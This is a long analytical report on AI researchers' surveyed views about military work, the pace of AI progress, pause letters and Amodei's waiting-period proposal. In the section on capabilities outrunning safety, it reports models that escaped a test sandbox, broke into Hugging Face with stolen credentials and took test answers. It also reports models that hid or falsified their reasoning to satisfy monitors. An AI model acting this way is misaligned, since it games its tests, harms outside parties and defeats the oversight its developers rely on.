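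Google nevertheless signed a new deal with the Pentagon in 2026. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts Turner's attempt to stop it from inside the company. Turner, who counts as an AI researcher by these surveys' definition because he had published at NeurIPS, raised the matter with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and tried to mobilise prominent researchers at a conference. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, and senior managers insisted that Google would not give in. When others did not reply, Turner wrote to the chief executive. After Google signed, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the company's AI principles "haven't changed". That is hard to accept for the period since 2018, given the deleted pledge, though it could be true of the principles as Google rewrote them in 2025.

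Turner's account also shows a weakness in survey questions that list resignation as one option among several. Turner resigned only after months of trying the others. A respondent who chooses "resign" may also plan to try the other options first, and an employer could then delay the resignation for a long time by taking meetings and giving assurances.

A Google director also resigned over the Pentagon contracts and called the decision "unavoidable", according to Collins (2026) in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October 2026 the BBC said it had spoken to several workers, including some who had recently resigned from Google DeepMind, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a full count of the resignations.

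Far fewer researchers are known to have left than the GovAI answers might suggest. In a laboratory of 1,000 researchers, 31% would be 310 people resigning or threatening to. Several things besides insincerity could explain the gap. People with the strongest objections may have left earlier or never joined a company with defense ambitions, and others may have resigned without giving a public reason. Some probably thought they could do more good by staying. Pay also matters, though it would have mattered in 2019 too. Most importantly, few of these employees faced the choice that Zhang and colleagues described, because their companies were supplying general-purpose models and had not asked them to build an autonomous weapon.

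General-purpose models make it much harder to refuse only some kinds of military work. In 2019 a researcher could decline to work on a weapon and join a logistics project instead. Someone who improves a large language model's reasoning in 2026 improves it for supply officers, intelligence analysts and people choosing targets, unless their employer's contract with the military excludes some of these uses. A researcher who supports military logistics but opposes autonomous weapons therefore has to rely on that contract or leave. A new survey would need to ask whether respondents would work on a general-purpose model that their employer licenses to the military for any lawful use.

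## Whether researchers want faster or slower progress

A researcher who refuses to build weapons may still want AI to advance quickly, so researchers need to be asked about pace separately. Only a few teams have done this, and their results seem to conflict. In one survey, researchers were split almost evenly between wanting faster and slower progress, but in another, clearly more of them opposed developing AI as fast as possible than supported it.

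### What can speed up or slow down

"AI progress" can refer to research (the ideas researchers publish), capability (what the best systems can do) or deployment (how widely people use them). Each can speed up or slow down without the others. If a company kept training better models for a year but released none, deployment would slow but capability would not. A cap on the computing power used to train any one model would probably slow the growth of capability without affecting most university research. If hospitals had to test diagnostic software before buying it, deployment would slow in healthcare but not in other industries.

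Researchers' preferences about pace also depend on who would slow down. Those who would welcome a slowdown by every laboratory might oppose one that applied only to their own employer or country, because they would expect rivals to carry on.

A slower rate also differs from a pause, which is a temporary halt, and from a permanent ban. Suppose AI would normally advance by 10 units a year. Halving that rate for two years would produce 10 units of progress instead of 20, as would stopping for one year and then resuming at full speed. But a pause requires a condition for ending it, and it gives everyone a year to prepare for what comes next. Under a slower rate, new systems keep arriving, and somebody has to keep measuring how fast they improve. A researcher could easily support one of these policies and oppose the other.

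### The AI Impacts question

In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked participants what worldwide speed of AI development over five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". Of those who answered, 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% "current speed", 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster".

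In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 675 of the 2,778 participants answered a question about the pace of progress. Of these, 38.4% wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower. That lead of 3.7 points has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so it is too small to show that more researchers want faster progress than slower. But about 105 people wanted much faster progress and only about 32 wanted much slower, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

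Four in five respondents chose the current speed or a modest change from it. So many chose the current speed that both opponents and supporters of a slowdown can claim a majority, since 65% wanted progress to continue at least as fast as it was going and 62% wanted it to go no faster.

The survey question's instruction about all projects removes one common worry. Many people who would like AI to advance more slowly fear that a slowdown would hold back only the most careful developers, or only the country that adopted it. A researcher in California with this fear might tell a politician to leave the pace alone, but could still answer "somewhat slower" in the survey because, under the instruction, Chinese laboratories and careless American ones would slow down too. Similarly, someone who hoped their own country would win a race had nothing to gain from choosing "much faster", since every competitor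 would also speed up.

This makes the answers a clearer measure of attitudes but a poor guide to support for any policy, because no real policy slows every project equally. A national law applies only in one country. A treaty needs inspectors, and some countries may refuse to sign it. A tax on computing power would probably hurt a university more than a trillion-dollar company. A respondent who chose "somewhat slower" could consistently oppose all of these measures, while one who chose "somewhat faster" could support compulsory safety tests that delay new models, for instance because they think a serious accident would set the field back by years.

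The Decoder's article on the AI Impacts survey presents the answers as an undecided verdict on whether AI development needs a pause, but none of the five options was a pause. The answers can't be used to count supporters of a pause. Support would be 5% or less if all of them had chosen "much slower", but some may have chosen "somewhat slower". A one-year pause followed by four years at normal speed would cut five years of progress by only a fifth, which many people would call "somewhat slower".

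"Current speed" is ambiguous too. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. People used to acceleration could take "current speed" to mean either the October 2023 rate or the current trend, in which the rate keeps rising. Holding the 2023 rate constant for five years would have felt like a slowdown to anyone who expected the trend to continue. Some of the 27% may have wanted a constant rate, while others may have wanted no interference.

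The answers also depend on the question's five-year period. Taken together, respondents' forecasts gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who expected such machines in 2047 was choosing a speed for roughly the first fifth of the time until then, and might have wanted quick progress while systems were weak and much slower progress near the end. Someone who expected them by 2028 was choosing a speed for the whole period. The two could agree completely about how carefully to handle powerful AI and still answer the question differently.

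Researchers who wanted more caution did not always want slower progress. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, 70% of respondents said more than it did at the time, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. The safety and pace questions went to different random subsets of participants, but if the two groups held similar views, the 70% who wanted more priority for safety research and the 65% who did not want slower progress must overlap by at least 35% of researchers. Many of these researchers presumably thought that safety research could catch up if it had more money and people. That position is reasonable as long as money and people advance safety about as quickly as they advance capabilities.

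### "As quickly as possible"

In the UCL survey, four in ten respondents disagreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible" and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. The remaining 31% or so did neither.

Tech Brew labels these figures "Slow down", but respondents could disagree with the statement without wanting a slowdown. Those who are content with the current pace should disagree if they think faster progress is possible. Even researchers who want somewhat faster progress might object to "as quickly as possible", because taken literally it leaves no time for testing.

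The UCL result is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts one. The 29% who agreed fall between the 16% in the AI Impacts survey who wanted much faster progress and the 38% who wanted any increase. The 40% who disagreed fall between the 35% who wanted slower progress and the 62% who wanted either slower progress or the current speed. The table shows one way that 1,000 hypothetical researchers whose preferences match the AI Impacts percentages exactly could have produced the UCL result.

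| Preferred pace | Researchers | Agree with "as quickly as possible" | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 48 | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Somewhat slower | 299 | 0 | 0 | 299 |
| Current speed | 269 | 0 | 216 | 53 |
| Somewhat faster | 228 | 134 | 94 | 0 |
| Much faster | 156 | 156 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 | 310 | 400 |

In this example, everyone who wants slower progress disagrees with the UCL statement, as do a fifth of those who like the current speed. Everyone who wants much faster progress agrees, along with just over half of those who want a modest increase. The splits are invented but plausible. One survey can look evenly divided while the other leans against speed, even if the respondents hold identical views.

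The two groups may still have held different views. Researchers could have become more cautious in the eight months between the earlier survey and the UCL one, or the wider range of researchers in the UCL survey could have been more cautious to begin with. But the percentages are easy to reconcile without assuming any difference in views, so they are not good evidence for either explanation.

The UCL statement also lacks the instruction to assume that every project changes speed together, so a researcher who would prefer the whole world to slow down might have agreed with it for fear of their own country falling behind its rivals. If many respondents reasoned this way, the 29% overstates how many wanted AI as a whole to advance at full speed. Others may have read "as quickly as possible" as "as quickly as is safely possible", which would also have raised agreement.

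Most of the respondents who opposed maximum speed in the UCL survey thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. Among all respondents, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were roughly equal, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Even if all of that 9% disagreed with the statement about speed, they would make up less than a quarter of the 40% who did. The others who disagreed may have thought that the benefits would still come after a delay, or that rushing would prevent some of them.

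Few respondents named pace as their main concern. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing worried people most about AI, 1.6% of answers concerned its speed and 1.0% concerned progress slowing down. They illustrate the worry about speed with a complaint that industry is putting AI into "almost everything", which is about deployment at least as much as research. Their example of the opposite worry is that development might stall after some years, which sounds more like a fear of technical limits than of regulation.

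Pace may still matter to these researchers despite the small numbers. Someone most worried about unemployment might want slower progress so that workers have time to retrain, but would still be counted under jobs. Many people presumably see speed as something that makes other problems better or worse rather than as a problem in itself.

### Pursuing, halting and dating AGI

One question in the 2025 AAAI survey was about the direction of AI research rather than its speed. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, while the other 23% gave priority to AGI.

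The 77% is good evidence that most respondents did not want AGI to be the field's main goal, but it does not show how fast they wanted the field to move. A researcher could prioritise an acceptable balance of risk and benefit and still want rapid progress on, say, software that finds tumours. The wording also made that option attractive, because hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance. Some respondents might have rejected the direct pursuit of AGI as a waste of money rather than as a danger, since 76% in the same survey thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

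In the AAAI survey, 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, according to The Decoder's report. Opposing a pause is consistent with supporting a careful balance of risk and benefit, as 77% did. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% took both positions (77 + 70 − 100).

Their reasons for opposing a halt are less clear. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, which appears to describe the same result, says that the majority either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. Researchers who objected only because they expected cheating might welcome a halt if inspectors could reliably detect secret training runs. If the 70% includes both groups, the share who opposed the idea of a halt is smaller, and the published figures don't show by how much. The AI Impacts survey avoided this ambiguity by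 telling respondents to assume that all projects would comply.

Up to 30% of the AAAI respondents may have supported a halt to AGI research, compared with the 5% who wanted "much slower" progress in the AI Impacts survey. This may partly be because such a halt need not affect the rest of AI. Someone could want laboratories to stop trying to build AGI and also want faster work on weather forecasting and drug discovery. If asked to choose a single speed for all AI progress, they might reasonably choose the current one.

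The survey's 475 respondents chose their own topics, so the percentages on AGI probably come from far fewer people. AAAI reports that slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If the share for AGI was between that and the 31% for embodied AI, about 150 to 260 people answered. The margin of error on the 70% would then be 6 or 7 points, which still leaves a clear majority against a halt. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people with firm opinions about AGI were probably the most likely to choose the topic.

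Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Unlike the UCL team, Field defined AGI, describing it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, so respondents had a fairly definite system in mind.

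Field found little consensus across the whole sample or within professional groups. The sample is too small to show how common each view is among researchers in general. About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and the respondents included fellows from an AI safety programme as well as published authors and doctoral students. The scale is also flawed because the option at its fast end refers to "more powerful and more general systems" without mentioning AGI, so a researcher who wanted better systems quickly but had no interest in AGI could have chosen it.

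The survey is more useful for what it suggests about why people hold their preferences. Respondents who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. If beliefs about control shape preferences about pace, some of the disagreement is about facts, and experiments on whether AI systems resist shutdown could reduce it. Preferences may also shape beliefs, because people who are keen on AGI have a motive to believe that an off switch will work.

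Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". This also suggests that many experts see no conflict between safety work and rapid progress. But the statement combines two claims, so a researcher who thinks safety work slows progress but is well worth the delay could not fully agree with it.

Researchers' views on pace may have changed since these surveys, but no team appears to have published a new one in 2026. The closest recent evidence is a July letter in which staff of several AI companies called on the US government to support international work on tools for pacing development. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told the magazine that they "don't want a pause".

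## Open letters and the arguments about slowing, pausing or banning

People cite several open letters as evidence of what researchers want, including *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company staff. Signatories usually put their names to a specific demand where employers and future critics can find them, a risk that anonymous survey respondents don't take. But a survey team knows how many people it invited and how many of those who answered disagreed. The organisers of a letter count only the people who sign, so they can't distinguish those who read it and refused from those who never heard of it.

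Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a rough count of the staff who signed the letter in July. There were 1,095 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI staff, about 4% of the 26,259 people LinkedIn listed as working there. Support among staff was therefore probably at least 4%, but it could have been 10% or 80%.

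Not all the signatories were AI researchers, either. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the day it appeared, includes the job titles recruiter, account executive and content producer. Of the 1,134 people on that copy, 267 signed anonymously, so nearly a quarter made no public commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their staff who signed were agreeing with their employers. Employees who sign a protest against their own company's military contracts take a bigger risk, and their signatures are better evidence of conviction.

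### What each text asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a week earlier. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would not have stopped other AI research or affected products already on the market.

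More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The early list also contained false signatures, including one for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said he disagreed with the letter's premise.

No pause followed. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop and blamed a "race to the bottom". The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law and to hearings in the US Congress. Both came after the letter, but also after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

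The institute's next major statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the attempt. The first signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, as well as the political strategist Steve Bannon. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories. The AI Safety Newsletter later counted more than 50,000 signatures.

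Signatories disagreed about what the statement asked for. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Both readings are possible because the statement sets conditions for ending the prohibition but no end date, and does not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met. It amounts to a long pause for a signatory who expects a scientific consensus within five years, and to a permanent ban for one who thinks nobody will ever be able to control superintelligence.

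The July 2026 signatories asked for much less. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By 2 August, there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026).

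| | March 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Pause | Conditional prohibition | Tools that would make pacing possible |
| What it covered | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Automated AI development at the most advanced companies |
| Start | Immediately | Not specified | No slowdown requested yet |
| End | After at least six months | When there is scientific consensus and public support | Not applicable |
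| Signatories | More than 30,000, from many fields | More than 50,000, from many fields | 1,324 AI company employees by 2 August |

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the July signatories disagreed among themselves. In comments that akrolsmir copied along with the names, David Clyde of OpenAI said he was afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

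Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the text was too soft. Mowshowitz replied that its ambiguity was deliberate and allowed people with different views of the danger to sign. The ambiguity was probably good tactics, but it makes the letter poor evidence of how many employees wanted their own company to slow down in July.

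### Amodei's proposal

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines possible legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit models to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Under it, the government could block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use.

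The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build better ones. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to improve future models, though its researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

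Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic also delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

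Two analyses estimate how much these waits would delay AI progress, both using a mathematical model of how AI might speed up its own development, built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

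The delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. If all research stopped during each 60-day wait, six generations of models would add 360 days. The two sets of estimates are not independent, and they describe a process that nobody has yet seen from start to finish. Still, they suggest that the proposal would add much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, unless the agency made the wait much longer.

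Some critics want AI development to stop, not just slow down. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and braking from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping the car. After reading the November essay, with its 14-day wait, he decided that 50 had been too generous and he should have written 85 km/h. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing to China.

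### Are capabilities outrunning safety work?

The case for slowing development has four premises: capabilities are advancing faster than safety work, people would use the extra time well, rivals could slow down together and check on one another, and the downsides of delay would be smaller than the harm it prevented. Amodei, Lifland and the July signatories accept these premises to very different degrees.

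Many of them cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, two of its models broke out of a closed environment by using a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and take the answers to the test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

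The incident did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

Many researchers doubted that existing systems would lead to such dangers. LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued publicly against the pause in April 2023, and LeCun thought it was too early to regulate dangerous systems that nobody knew how to design. Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently in the world. Models have since broken into another company's computers, so it is now hard to argue that they are too weak to do harm on their own.

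The incident is strong evidence that safety work had fallen behind at OpenAI, but weaker evidence for Amodei's estimate of what agents could do within a year. The models were trying to get a better test score, and better-secured test environments might prevent a repeat. Amodei replies that similar though less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected to the 2023 letter for a different reason, arguing that imagined future dangers distract from harms that companies already cause, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Someone could accept this argument and still support a slowdown, but a slowdown would do little about those harms. For example, a company could wait 60 days before using a model for research and, during that time, still underpay the people who label its data.

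### What unnamed employees can establish

In late November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

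Two dozen people are enough to establish that a serious internal debate exists, particularly if they described it independently. The companies' replies support this: OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "the hardest safety work is still ahead" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Anthropic's alignment lead had also written publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

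The interviews do not show how common these doubts are. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 employees in July by the LinkedIn count, so "many" could mean 50 or 5,000. Mills also spoke to people outside the companies, and a reporter looking into a dispute about safety will naturally hear from the most worried people. The article's headline, "models too powerful to ever release", is stronger than the view of the sources who expected a fix.

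Readers also have no way to weigh the sources' motives or expertise. An engineer who ran the containment tests knows much more about the models' behaviour than a colleague who only heard about the tests, but both could count as familiar with the debate. Some sources may have wanted to pressure executives, since several said they feared their leaders would put profits ahead of safety. Anonymity also lets people report what they could lose their jobs for saying openly, so the lack of names is not a reason to dismiss them. An anonymous survey of all staff could show how common the doubts are, and outside evaluators could check the claims about the models.

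### Would people use the extra time well?

Amodei objected to slowing down in 2023 because he thought nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He writes that studying the weak models available then to learn how to align powerful ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models are similar enough to future dangerous ones to be worth studying. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says that safety teams already have to rush every few months to prevent new risks, and that they will eventually face problems that take longer to solve.

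The bacteria comparison is a problem for Amodei, because someone could make the same complaint in 2028 about the models of 2026. If researchers learn most from the strongest models, delaying those models also delays some of the safety research. His waiting period partly avoids this. Anthropic's version forbids using a new model for capabilities research during the wait, but the company can still study the model or use it for safety research. The boundary between capabilities and safety research may be hard to enforce, though, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

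Anthropic says the extra time from delaying pre-training let it move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That work is useful, particularly after the Hugging Face incident, but it does not show that anyone understands a model's goals any better. Soares doubts that human security measures or oversight would hold back a superintelligent system at all.

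Lifland accepts that the time would be valuable but thinks researchers need much more of it. He thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and that getting the risk very low would take many years. If he is right, a four-month delay might still help prevent smaller accidents, but it would not make superintelligence safe. People who agree with him about the difficulty have less reason to support Amodei's plan on its own and more reason to support an international pause.

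### Could rivals hold back together?

Even companies that want to slow down have a reason not to go first. Suppose two laboratories each value slowing down together at 3 and racing each other at 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this situation, known as a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and get 1. If each could check what the other was doing, it could slow down on the condition that its rival did too, and neither could expect to get 4 by racing alone.

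The July letter was largely a request for the means to make such checks. Nolan reports that companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to everyone at once. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also urged companies to coordinate, writing in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But agreements between competitors to limit output can break antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

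A waiting period is particularly hard to check from outside, because it depends on which model a company's own researchers are using. Amodei proposes embedding evaluators inside companies, as some banking regulators do with their supervisors. That could work in the United States, where a law could require it. It is much less likely that China would let foreign evaluators work inside its laboratories, or that American companies would welcome Chinese ones.

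The most common objection to slowing down is that a rival country would carry on regardless. Dylan Moore of OpenAI signed the July letter but insisted that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Amodei would use that lead to make a slowdown at home possible, while seeking cooperation with China and keeping export controls on advanced chips. Lifland replies that the lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he thinks are necessary, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. The objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by one country, but much weaker against a short one or against preparing for a treaty.

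Other researchers worry about who would gain power from a slowdown. Luke Drago of the AI company Thinking Machines warned that many proposals would put control of AI in a few hands, though he signed the letter in the hope of a better mechanism. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI pointed out that rules covering only public models could push the strongest capabilities into private systems that few people can use. That concern became more pressing in November, when Mills reported that insiders were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. The company would then control the most capable systems, and outsiders would find it harder to examine them. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

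Governments could also misuse a power to slow companies down. Nolan describes how the Trump administration restricted some advanced models and allowed others over two months in mid-2026, with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions. That would limit arbitrary decisions, but officials would still have to use their own judgment because there is no settled way to measure how dangerous a model is.

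Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed the July letter even though he was firmly opposed to regulatory capture and wary of how governments might use AI.

The capture objection fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. A company with billions in revenue can pay for audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators, while a small competitor may struggle to. But the waiting period applies to models that are much stronger than earlier ones, so it would slow the leading companies most and give others time to catch up. Exempting small developers from the expensive requirements would answer the objection better than abandoning the waiting period.

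### What would delay cost?

One of the best arguments for advancing AI quickly comes from Amodei's own writing. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and describes how his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, some people would die because of a slowdown.

The disagreement over delaying advanced AI depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, postponing it by a year would result in about 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a year's delay would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points (30 million / 8 billion). By this calculation, someone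 who thinks a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9% should accept the delay, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should not, because even eliminating that risk would be too small a reduction.

This calculation probably overstates the harm that Amodei's proposed measures would do, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and a waiting period would not stop work on new ones. It also leaves out smaller catastrophes and everyone who might live in the future, and counting future people changes the result enormously. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The reasoning is that if humanity's future could last billions of years, even a 1% chance of losing it outweighs a delay of millions.

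Few people alive today would accept that trade, since they would suffer from the delay without seeing any of its benefits. Someone who gives great weight to future people can also doubt that a very long delay would reduce the risk. Researchers might run out of useful work to do on old models, or a government might use its control over AI to entrench itself.

A delay could also last longer than its supporters intended. Governments might write a pause into law and then find that no politician wanted to take responsibility for ending it. The October 2025 statement faces this objection because people could disagree forever about whether a scientific consensus existed. Amodei's waiting period would normally end after a set number of days, which makes an indefinite delay less likely, but it would end even if the company had learned nothing about how to make its model safe.

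## Differences by employer, country, gender and beliefs about AGI

The share of researchers who hold a view depends partly on who was sampled. Of the US experts Pew surveyed, 55% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. McClain and colleagues report that this figure was 60% among experts at colleges and universities and 39% among those at private companies. With equal numbers from each group, the average would have been about 50%, so there was probably a majority only because academics outnumbered company staff.

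### Employer

The 21-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even if only 150 company experts had answered, the gap's margin of error would be about 9 points. The two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the academics were not simply more suspicious of powerful institutions.

Company experts may be more confident in companies because they know about safeguards that outsiders can't see. They may also be defending their employers, or people who distrust companies may have stayed in universities. A survey that followed the same people as they changed jobs could test the last explanation by checking whether those who joined companies were already more confident. Almost four in ten company experts lacked confidence in companies, so loyalty to employers doesn't determine everyone's view.

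In the UCL survey, company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But O'Donovan and colleagues found that similar shares in every sector thought that most people don't understand those risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Company researchers seem to think more often than academics that this lack of understanding leads to excessive fear.

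Researchers in firms were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry about AI (7%, against 4% elsewhere). This fits with their view of public fears, since someone who thinks AI is less powerful than advertised has reason to find both the excitement and the alarm overdone. Jobs were named by 9% of company respondents and 7% of the others, and the environment by 2% of academics and almost nobody in firms.

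The sectors barely differed on other topics. Karanam reports that about 3% in both academia and industry named existential risk as their greatest worry. Researchers in both sectors also gave similar answers about permission to use training data and, in the GovAI survey, about sharing research.

"Industry" covers a bank's data scientist as well as a researcher at OpenAI, so these comparisons could hide differences between the leading AI companies and everyone else. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people, including 11 current or former research scientists at leading companies and nine academics. The academics were more sceptical that AI systems would build better successors in an accelerating loop. Participants were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers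 or governments if an AI system crosses them. Almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave than for the number who held each view. The team recruited seven participants because they had written papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. It is therefore unsurprising that 20 of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks.

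A small 2023 survey suggests that some company staff support constraints on their own employers. GovAI's *New Survey* reports how far 51 experts agreed with 50 safety and governance practices for companies trying to build AGI, on a scale from -2 to 2. Staff of those companies averaged 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people in civil society and 1.16 for academics. But the organisers invited people they considered leading experts, and those from companies may have worked mostly on safety or policy. The difference was also not significant for any single practice, so the survey can't show which practices company staff favoured more than academics did.

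### Country

In GovAI's 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in China trusted Chinese technology companies and the Chinese state more than researchers educated in the United States did. They also trusted Western technology companies more, so national loyalty could explain only part of the difference.

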